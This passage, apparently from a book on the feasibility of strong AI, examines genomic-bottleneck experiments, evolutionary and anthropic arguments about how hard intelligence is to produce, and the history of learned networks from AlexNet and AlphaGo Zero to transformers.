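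The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for wiring them instead. A short rule can wire up any number of neurons. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

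Zador's main conclusion, that animals don't learn most of what they do, counts against the simplest version of the learning reply. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A newborn brain therefore has a strong inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some things much more easily than others, and is far from the blank notebook Turing imagined.

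Zador described two nested processes, in which evolution adjusts the wiring rules over generations and learning adjusts the connections within one lifetime. A network that starts from random parameters has been through neither, so its training must accomplish what both do in animals. This would explain why artificial networks need so many more examples than children do. The builder of such a network therefore has to supply a great deal of data or find some of the structure that evolution builds into animals.

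Zador thought that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. His evidence shows that animals start with useful structure, but it doesn't rule out other structures that would also work. He also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's use of language, but this soon stopped being true.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can specify a working network. Like Nielsen, they used handwritten digits. Their network had 800 hidden units and 636,010 parameters, and it reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training.

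A second, much smaller network played the part of the genome. Each unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of connected units produces all the weights. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks in turn:

1. Train the large network briefly on 10,000 images.
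2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's imitation of them.
4. Repeat, 500 times in all.

The "genome", a small network with 1,973 parameters, one for every 322 in the large network, generated a network that classified 94% of digits correctly with no further training. A genome with 613 parameters still achieved 79%. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the weights fit together and not just their typical sizes.

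Compression varied widely across other tasks. A network for the video game BeamRider still played almost perfectly when the "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller. The accuracy of a network for colour photographs dropped from 89% to 76% at 92-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah that learns to run, Shuvaev and colleagues focused on only 4.9-fold compression. The "genome" for digits did not help in learning to recognise clothes, so it had not captured anything general about seeing.

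*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the method, whose "genome" encodes a range of probable values for each weight. This is closer to Myers's point that no two neurons are alike. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports highly compressed networks that performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, including parity, which had caused so much trouble for the perceptron. But a SciTechDaily article about the 2024 experiments put the brain's compression at 400,000-fold and said that technology could not yet match it.

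These experiments are decent evidence that a short description can produce a network that works from the start, but much weaker evidence that somebody could have found the description directly. Shuvaev and colleagues got their description by repeatedly training the large network and then compressing the result. They used gradient descent at both levels because evolutionary search would have been too slow.

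### Short and still hard to find

A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line of text, but there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second for ten billion years would test about 3 × 10^35 of them, a negligible fraction. The number of possible designs that 125 million bits, Nielsen's figure, can encode has more than 37 million digits. So the genome argument does almost nothing to answer the fear that people will never find the right design.

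A 256-bit key is the worst case for a search, though. Only one key opens the lock, whereas billions of different human genomes produce intelligent people, although these genomes are so similar that this helps less than their number suggests. More importantly, a key with 255 correct bits works no better than a random one. If the lock clicked for every correct bit, a burglar would need at most 256 tries instead of 10^77.

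Evolution must have had some feedback on partial progress, because every ancestor of the human brain had to work well enough to keep its owner alive. So there was at least one path of small, useful changes from no brain to a human one. It matters a great deal whether such paths are common or life on Earth happened to find a rare one.

### If evolution could do it

Moravec argued from the 1970s on that evolution makes AI look achievable. He compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers later stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people probably can too, within centuries. He reasoned that people should be much faster because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead.

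This argument moves too quickly from what evolution did to what people can do. Evolution also produced the living cell, and by 2010 nobody had built one from non-living chemicals, despite decades of work and countless examples to study. Foresight helps only if engineers can foresee the right things. Chalmers mentioned other objections, such as that evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to duplicate, but he thought the argument still made a reasonable initial case.

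Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem is not terribly difficult, so clever engineers will solve it by some method. They noted that the confidence in clever engineers has to come from outside the argument, and that someone with enough of it would not need to mention evolution. This is a serious gap for the ingenuity claim, because human cleverness is what is in dispute.

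In the other version, engineers copy evolution's method and breed programs on very fast computers. This needs much less ingenuity and much more computing power. Both versions depend on evolution having found intelligence fairly reliably. If it needed extraordinary luck, its success is only weak evidence that engineers could find a design too.

### What people can infer from their own existence

Shulman and Bostrom argued that intelligence could be very improbable even though it arose on Earth, because this evidence suffers from an observation selection effect. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose, however unlikely that was.

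Suppose the universe has 10^20 planets with life, and there are two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the easy hypothesis, it arises on one in 10^3 of these planets. Under the hard hypothesis, it arises on one in 10^12. Suppose also that every civilisation has the same number of members, and that people think the two hypotheses equally likely before considering their own existence.

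Philosophers have two main rules for such cases, which give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, in proportion to the number of those observers.

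| | Easy (1 in 10^3) | Hard (1 in 10^12) | Odds, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilisations | 10^17 | 10^8 | |
| SSA: share of observers who find that intelligence arose on their planet | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| SIA: weight for the number of observers | 10^17 | 10^8 | 1,000,000,000 to 1 |

Human existence is no evidence either way under SSA, but it is overwhelming evidence for the easy hypothesis under SIA. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a million to one, someone who used SIA would still think the easy one a thousand times as likely.

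The number of planets matters too. If there were only a million, the chance that any civilisation existed would be one in a million under the hard hypothesis. Human existence would then strongly favour the easy hypothesis under SSA as well. In a big enough universe, a civilisation is bound to arise somewhere even if the hard hypothesis is true, and only planets where one arises have anyone to consider the question.

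Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how SSA and SIA give different answers. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, this was certain given heads and had a 1% chance given tails, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, she should have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads before she saw her room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favors heads by the same factor, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

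SIA gives the more sensible answer there, but strange results elsewhere. Anyone who uses it and gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them must become certain that it does. It seems unwise to be a billion to one confident about the evolution of brains because of such a rule. Someone who rejects SIA has to look at the details of how evolution went.

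### Octopuses and crows

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the selection effect applies only to the steps that led to the observers. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which human evolution did not require. If we began by thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of inhabited Earth-like planets, finding it here would make the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. Clever animals outside the human line of descent provide the same kind of evidence.

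Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved to be fairly clever separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a worm's nervous system to a fairly clever animal was probably not a fluke.

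This evidence has two gaps. All these animals inherited neurons, and perhaps some less obvious feature that made large brains possible, from the same ancestor, so their intelligence could all depend on one early stroke of luck. Also, no second species has reached human level, so the step from crow to human has no independent confirmation. The absence of a second species may not mean much, because the first to reach that level takes over the planet and leaves little room for another. Shulman listed the possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the last step from crow or chimpanzee is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

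Engineers should worry more about the last two possibilities than biologists do. A chess program can beat every human and still be useless as a starting point for anything else, and the same might be true of some clever animals' intelligence. If so, these animals would make the problem look easier than it is.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 from the timing of evolution that intelligence is probably very rare. The average time intelligence takes to evolve has no obvious connection with how long a planet stays habitable, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close. Intelligence probably takes either much less time than that or much more. If it took much less, people should have appeared early in Earth's history instead of after 4.5 billion years. It therefore probably takes much more, which would mean that intelligence never evolves on most habitable planets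 and that Earth is a lucky exception.

Carter's model has a number of "hard steps", each of which would be expected to take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n of them within time t is proportional to t^n. So among the planets that produce intelligence within a habitable period T, the share that have done so by time t is

(t/T)^n

Earth is about 4.54 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T is about 0.8. If there were one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. The share falls to 52% with three hard steps, about 22% with seven, and 1.3% with twenty. With a hundred, only one in billions would have finished that early.

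This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the problem with burglars who each have one hour to pick five locks. Most fail, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that takes 100 hours on average is picked about as quickly as one that takes 10, because all five have to open within the hour. Shulman and Bostrom add that the same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average.

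The model also limits when the hard steps could have happened, which is more useful to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were seven hard steps, the chance of two in that period is under 1%. Most of the difficulty should therefore lie earlier, in problems such as the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers don't have to solve to build AI.

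In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. They proposed that each major development had to wait until conditions on Earth allowed it. For example, complex animals need a lot of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up. Humans may then have appeared roughly when conditions allowed. Mills and colleagues also doubted that developments which seem to have happened only once were really unique. Other lineages might have made the same change and died out, or the first to succeed might have crowded out the rest.

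If they are right, Carter's argument for extreme rarity fails, because the delay came from slow geological change rather than improbable biological steps. Engineers wouldn't face that delay, since they don't have to wait for oxygen. But this is a rival explanation of the same dates, and the dates can't show that the biological steps were easy once conditions were right. To show that, somebody would have to find traces of a second origin for one of the supposedly unique steps, or find life on other planets.

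The evidence moderately favours the view that brains like a crow's are not a freak accident, and it is less informative about the step from there to human intelligence. It makes the ingenuity claim somewhat less likely than it would be if intelligence had no precedents, but falls far short of refuting it.

### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution found intelligence without unusual luck, repeating the process could cost far too much. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing it would take to simulate all the nervous systems of the past billion years within a single year. They started with 10^19 insects and gave each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life:

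10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 1,000 = 10^37 operations per second

Their estimates ranged from 10^31 for cruder neuron models to 10^44 for much more detailed ones, though their inputs seem to put the low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. They thought another century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap. If intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^12, simulating a single planet would almost certainly fail to produce it, and success would take up to 10^12 times as much computation.

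Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of evolution's work went into things like immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have already proved lethal. Evolution also had no goal of producing intelligence, which uses energy and often brings too little benefit to an animal that will soon die anyway. Engineers could select programs directly for reasoning and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom said that such shortcuts might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they had no good basis for choosing among these figures.

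The lowest estimate, 10^31 operations per second for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used perhaps 10^26 to 10^27. If training on roughly that scale ever produces strong AI, it will have taken less than a ten-billionth of the operations in the lowest estimate.

Gradient descent is one likely source of such savings. Natural selection gets very little information from each animal, roughly how many offspring it left, and that information has to be spread over the whole genome. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter from each batch of examples, which comes to 23,860 corrections at a time in Nielsen's small network. But it needs a network to train, and people still had to find one that could learn to do more than recognize digits.

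## Learned networks replace hand-written recognition, 2012 to 2019

In 2012, in the largest contest for recognising objects in photographs, a learned network beat programs with hand-designed features by a wide margin. Between 2011 and 2017, networks also overtook older methods in speech recognition, translation and the board game Go. The learning reply is based mostly on these successes.

### The ImageNet contest

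ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, which workers hired over the internet checked by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest that grew out of it. From 2010, teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories and then tested them on new ones. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error only if all five were wrong, so random guessing would fail 99.5% of the time. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph might show both a Labrador and a football but have only one official label.

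The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features much like HOG. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the later winners, up to the last contest in 2017:

| Year | Winner | Features | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | learned | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
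| 2013 | Clarifai | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | learned | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The usual comparison of its 15.3% error rate with the runner-up's 26.2% slightly overstates its advantage, because the 15.3% came from combining several networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that a single network made 18.2% errors, which would still have won easily. Averaging the predictions of five networks cut this to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet cut it to 15.3%.

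The 2012 runner-up, which used hand-designed features, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The categories had changed somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact, but hand design seems to have stalled. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used networks like AlexNet. Some vision researchers wondered whether the success would carry over to finding objects in a scene, where detectors built on HOG averaged about 0.3 out of 1. By 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley had adapted AlexNet to that task and scored above 0.5.

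The contest's human benchmark came mostly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the 2014 report on the contest. *Deep learning*, a later chapter of Nielsen's textbook, describes how Karpathy trained himself to label the pictures. He took about a minute per picture and became very good at identifying dog breeds. He got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same sample. A second expert, who had practiced less, got 12% wrong, and about half of those errors happened because the expert didn't think of the right label. So when ResNet got only 3.57% wrong a year later, it had beaten a person at remembering 1,000 labels as well as at recognizing what was in the pictures.

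### How convolution works

In Nielsen's digit network, every hidden unit connects to every pixel, and the network has to learn which pixels are neighbours. AlexNet uses convolution instead. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes one number at each position.

Take a filter of three rows and three columns in which every row is −1, 0, 1. Suppose it slides along a strip of picture three pixels high and five wide, dark on the left and bright on the right, so that every row of pixels reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. At each position the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results:

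| Columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Sum for one row | Total for three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 0 where the picture is uniform and 3 near the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 3, 3, 0, so the same nine weights detect it in its new place. Dalal and Triggs built this comparison between the pixels on either side into HOG by hand, whereas in a convolutional network training sets the nine weights.

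Each layer has many filters. The next layer applies its own filters to their outputs, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Between some layers, the network keeps only the largest output in each small block. This step, called pooling, makes the exact position of a feature matter less.

Because a filter uses the same weights across the whole image, it needs very few. Nielsen counts 26 parameters for a five-by-five filter with its bias, so twenty filters need 520, while the first layer of his small digit network needed 23,550. The reduction is much larger for photographs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,944 parameters. Connecting each of the layer's 290,400 units to every input would take about 44 billion.

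Convolution builds in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. People supplied this inductive bias, partly from studying brains. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a layered network on their findings in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with gradient descent in 1989. A fairly shallow understanding of the brain had helped here, although Allen and Greaves thought that builders needed a deep one.

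### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet has eight layers of weights:

| Layer | Filters or units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 443,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.8 million |
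| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
| 8, output | 1,000 units, one per category | 4.1 million |

The network has about 60 million parameters, roughly 2,500 times as many as the digit network. The five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of them, yet removing any of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

With so many parameters, a network can memorise its training pictures instead of learning anything general. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far fewer than the number of parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced memorisation in two main ways. They trained on up to 2,048 randomly shifted and mirrored versions of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half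 at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

AlexNet's units also output max(0, z) instead of using the function σ, whose flat stretches slow down learning. The new function has a slope of 1 for every positive total. In a test on a smaller network, this change cut the training passes needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. Training the full network still took about 90 passes through the data, which ran for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

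After training, the 96 filters in the first layer detected edges of various widths and angles, and blobs of colour, though nobody had programmed the network to detect edges. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split the network between two graphics cards, and in every run the filters on one card mostly ignored colour while those on the other mostly responded to it.

In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that a leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because its neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers had a point, but vision systems turned out to work without that insight. Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the long wait after 1986 to deep networks needing far more labelled data and computing power than anyone then had. If they are right, a lack of ingenuity explains only part of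 the delay, such as the time it took to think of dropout and to settle on a better activation function than the sigmoid.

### Speech and translation

In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used a network with seven hidden layers to help transcribe telephone conversations. The error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The network replaced only the stage of the system that estimates which of about 9,000 speech fragments a short stretch of sound belongs to. They kept the pronunciation dictionary and the model of likely word sequences.

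The stage that the network replaced had also learned from data, so the network replaced a shallower kind of learning. Hand-written knowledge had lost in speech recognition much earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) dates its defeat to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency. Some entrants built in human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

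Translation followed a similar path. Google's older translator matched phrases using statistics from millions of translated sentences, and in 2016 the company began replacing it with a network. One part of the network turns a sentence into lists of numbers, and another produces the translation from them piece by piece. Nobody had entered a grammar of either language. People who knew both languages scored the results from 0 to 6. For English to French, the older system averaged 4.93, the network 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed almost two thirds of the gap. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences, which probably made the network look closer to human translators than it would have on a whole document.

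### Go without human games

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It had begun by learning to imitate human players. In October 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and never saw a human game. It learns as follows:

1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner.
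2. A search uses p and v to choose which continuations to explore. It makes 1,600 explorations and records the share π that began with each move.
3. The program picks its move according to π and plays on against itself to the end of the game. The rules of Go then give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

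The first term pushes v towards the actual result, and the second pushes p towards π. For example, if the network gives a move a probability of 20% but 1,200 of the 1,600 explorations begin with it, π for that move is 75%, and training raises p towards it. The improved p guides the next search, which can find still better moves.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. The DeepMind team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. The network trained on human games had evidently learned the experts' limitations as well. But AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training to follow ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost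 at once.

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and scoring of Go, the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent, the search method and the architecture. The architecture came from ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner, in which each group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Switching to this design raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by more than 600 points. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of games.

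### The argument in steps

The learning reply can now draw on a real record:

1. People could not write down how to recognise objects, transcribe speech, translate or play Go well enough, and trained networks did these things much better.
2. The networks belong to one family. All consist of layers of simple units, and gradient descent sets their weights from examples or from the results of play.
3. So builders do not always need to know how a task is done in order to build a machine that does it.
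4. General intelligence is probably enough like these tasks that some architecture and training method will produce it, and people are capable of finding them.
5. So human ingenuity is probably enough to build strong AI.

Step 3 follows deductively from step 1, since a single success without understanding refutes the claim that builders always need understanding. Step 5 follows from step 4, but step 4 is uncertain. Step 2 is evidence for step 4, because a method that works on very different tasks is more likely to work on the next one.

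The evidence for step 4 is decent but uneven. The same ResNet design worked on photographs and Go boards, which have little in common. Nielsen also mentions a network that learned seven video games from the pixels on the screen and outperformed human experts at three, though it was really one architecture trained separately for each game. But all these tasks had a clear score that was easy to compute, and either millions of examples or a perfect simulator. Running a company offers neither, because each big decision happens once and its results may take years to appear. Researchers also tended to choose tasks that suited their methods, so the sample is biased towards success.

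### How much people still supplied

Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, drew a much stronger lesson from the same history. He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which satisfies them and helps at first but later holds back progress. General methods that use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtake these programs. He thought the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only methods for finding and capturing that complexity. He can therefore accept nearly everything Minsky said about the variety of mental machinery and still expect builders to succeed.

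The roboticist Rodney Brooks, formerly of MIT, answered him within about a week. Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, argued that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere:

- People designed convolution, so that networks would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture.
- They put knowledge into the labels of enormous training sets.
- They still had to design a suitable architecture and training procedure for most problems.

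Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave these out of the account. He also thought networks made mistakes because of what people had failed to build in. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour in different lighting.

Brooks is right about the labour, and Sutton's history is a bit too simple. Deep Blue, one of his main examples, used a largely hand-designed scoring formula. Choosing the right architecture could also matter as much as it did for AlphaGo. So the record doesn't support the claim that strong AI needs hardly any ingenuity. But the learning reply is only that people have enough, and in each of these cases they did. They also needed much less of it than the people who wrote rules by hand. The assumption behind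 convolution can be stated in one sentence and applies to nearly any object, while several of the choices in HOG worked better for detecting people than cars.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an architecture that assumes much less about images than convolution does. It did worse than convolutional networks when it trained only on the contest's pictures. With about 300 million pictures it did slightly better and took less computing to train. Brooks had expected that making networks learn what convolution provides would take many orders of magnitude more computing. At least in this case, more data could replace most of what convolution assumes about images. A reader of Brooks's post argued that people should build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones, a middle position that has held up fairly well.

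Brooks also complained that networks need vast amounts of data and electricity. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use 2,500 watts and the human brain uses 20. A shortage of data or electricity could stop a project, but that would not mean its builders lacked ingenuity.

### Whether the tasks were easier than they looked

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in 2018 that people were drawing the wrong conclusion from these successes, and had learned more about the tasks than about networks. Any behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and researchers had known for decades that a large enough network can represent almost any function. In the 2010s they discovered that the functions for labelling photographs or transcribing speech are simple enough to fit in a network of practical size and to estimate from the available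 data. That discovery doesn't show whether networks can learn tasks whose functions are larger or harder to estimate.

An experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, first published in 2016, fits this view. They trained standard image networks on 50,000 small pictures after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still learned to reproduce the random labels for all the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures too. The architecture and training method were the same in both cases, so success on new pictures must have depended on some regularity in the real task that suited them.

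Darwiche added that people had lowered the standard. Early researchers wanted translations good enough for government intelligence work, where a mistake might cause a political crisis, while someone reading a French web page is happy to get the gist. He also thought most of these tasks barely reach the level of animal abilities, since dogs respond to speech and eagles see better than any machine.

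Darwiche distinguished a function from a model of how something works. A function trained on past fires might predict an alarm whenever there is a fire. Someone who knows that the alarm responds to smoke can also predict that a guest's cigarette will set it off, without having seen that happen. Darwiche doubted that a network of practical size could handle every such new situation, and wanted researchers to combine learned functions with explicit models and reasoning.

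AlphaGo was one of his examples because it combined networks with search, and he said nobody knew whether a network alone could play competitively. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search, and at 3,055 when the network alone played the move it gave the highest probability. The early AlphaGo that beat a professional, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in 2015 was rated 3,144. So a network without lookahead could play at about professional level, but search added more than 2,000 points.

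Darwiche's point weakens step 4 but does little to support the ingenuity claim. If seeing and translating turned out to be simpler than experts had believed, experts may be wrong about other abilities too. The brain also shows that a physical network of about 100 trillion connections can do everything a human mind does. His other condition, that people can find the right settings with the data and computing power they have, remains open. The brain is weaker evidence on this, because evolution had shaped much of it before any learning began.

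### The first step fallacy

Dreyfus had watched AI researchers announce promising starts several times since the 1960s. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus 2012), he called their mistake the "first step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step on a path that reaches the goal. Someone who climbs a hill gets nearer the sky but cannot reach it by climbing. Dreyfus wrote this before AlexNet, but his argument applies equally to step 4.

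Nielsen made a similar point about networks in particular. He wrote that optimists in every period, including earlier advocates of logic and expert systems, have claimed that their "super-special weapon" would make AI fairly easy. He suggested judging how powerful a field's ideas are by how far the field has divided into specialties. Medicine split into immunology, epidemiology and the rest as it accumulated deep ideas, until no single person could master them all. In about 2015 one person could still master most of the deep ideas in deep learning, so Nielsen thought it was at least several decades from producing general AI.

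This measure is ingenious, but it depends on the assumption that AI needs many deep ideas, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. If the learning reply is right, a few ideas are enough for a great deal of progress, and the field could succeed while it is still easy to master.

Early success can be evidence of later success, though Dreyfus is right that it doesn't guarantee it. How good the evidence is depends on what happened when people pushed further. Cyc never got as far as learning for itself. With networks, the ImageNet error fell from 16.4% to 3.57% in three years as the winners grew from 8 layers to 152. That looks more like sustained progress than an early success that stalled, though size was not the only cause. Before ResNet, adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse even on its own training data, so people needed another idea to keep making networks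 deeper.

The error rate was also a poor measure of the distance to strong AI. A program with a perfect score would only have been able to name 1,000 kinds of object, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Through most of the 2010s, adding a second ability usually meant training a second network. Language models later provided a better test because a single network could do many tasks.

### What universal approximation proves

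People sometimes defend networks with a theorem instead of a track record. In 1989 George Cybenko proved the best-known version of the universal approximation theorem. Let f be any continuous function of several inputs, each between 0 and 1, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer such that, for every input x,

|f(x) − Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

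where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the weight on its output.

In the simplest case, with a single input, a unit with a very large weight acts as a switch. For example, σ(1000(x − 0.4)) is almost 0 when x is clearly below 0.4 and almost 1 when x is clearly above it. Subtracting σ(1000(x − 0.6)) leaves a block of height 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Enough narrow blocks of different heights can approximate any continuous curve as closely as desired.

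So if some human ability is a continuous function of its inputs, a network that approximates it exists. But people may not be able to build it. The theorem doesn't limit the network to a practical size. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a digit picture could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible pictures, and a network with a separate block for each would not fit in the universe. The theorem also doesn't cover how to find the weights, or how many examples that would take.

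A small network that solves a problem can exist and still be almost impossible to find by training. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed this in 2017 with a version of the parity problem from *Perceptrons*. The task is to look at a row of 30 switches and say whether an odd number of those in a secret subset are on. A network with a few dozen hidden units can compute the answer. But there are about a billion possible subsets, and the slopes that gradient descent follows are almost the same for all of them, so they contain almost no information about which subset is right. Guessing most of the subset correctly doesn't help either, because the answers are no better than chance until the whole subset is right. In the experiments, networks with around 30 inputs did no better than chance.

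The learning reply doesn't need the theorem, because its evidence is that training found good settings for photographs, speech, translation and Go. The parity result is more troubling, since it shows that gradient descent can fail completely on a task that can be described in one sentence. Nielsen wrote that people understood very poorly why gradient descent works as well as it does, and why networks with so many parameters do well on new examples. Builders can use the method without that explanation, but without it they have to train and test a network to find out whether it can learn a new ability, as with Go, or will fail, as with parity.

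## From recognition to general-purpose systems, 2017 to 2026

By 2026, nine years after AlphaGo Zero, a single network could translate a contract, write a program and work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game. If this progress took many brilliant ideas, people who doubt human ingenuity can reasonably wonder whether such ideas will keep coming. The argument from learned networks looks stronger if a few ideas were enough and the rest of the progress came from more data and computing power.

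Most of the change came from five developments. Researchers found a better architecture, a training task that needs no labels, and a way to predict how much better a larger network would perform. They then added two kinds of further training, one based on human preferences and one on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Attention

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google described the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all later language models and the one Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for their test on photographs. Most earlier language networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a fixed number of values as a summary of everything so far. The summary has to drop details as the text gets longer, and training is slow because the network can't process the 500th word before the 499th.

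A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each word and passes information between the lists in a step called attention. It uses weights learned in training to turn each word's list into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To score how relevant one word is to another, it multiplies the first word's key by the second word's query, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

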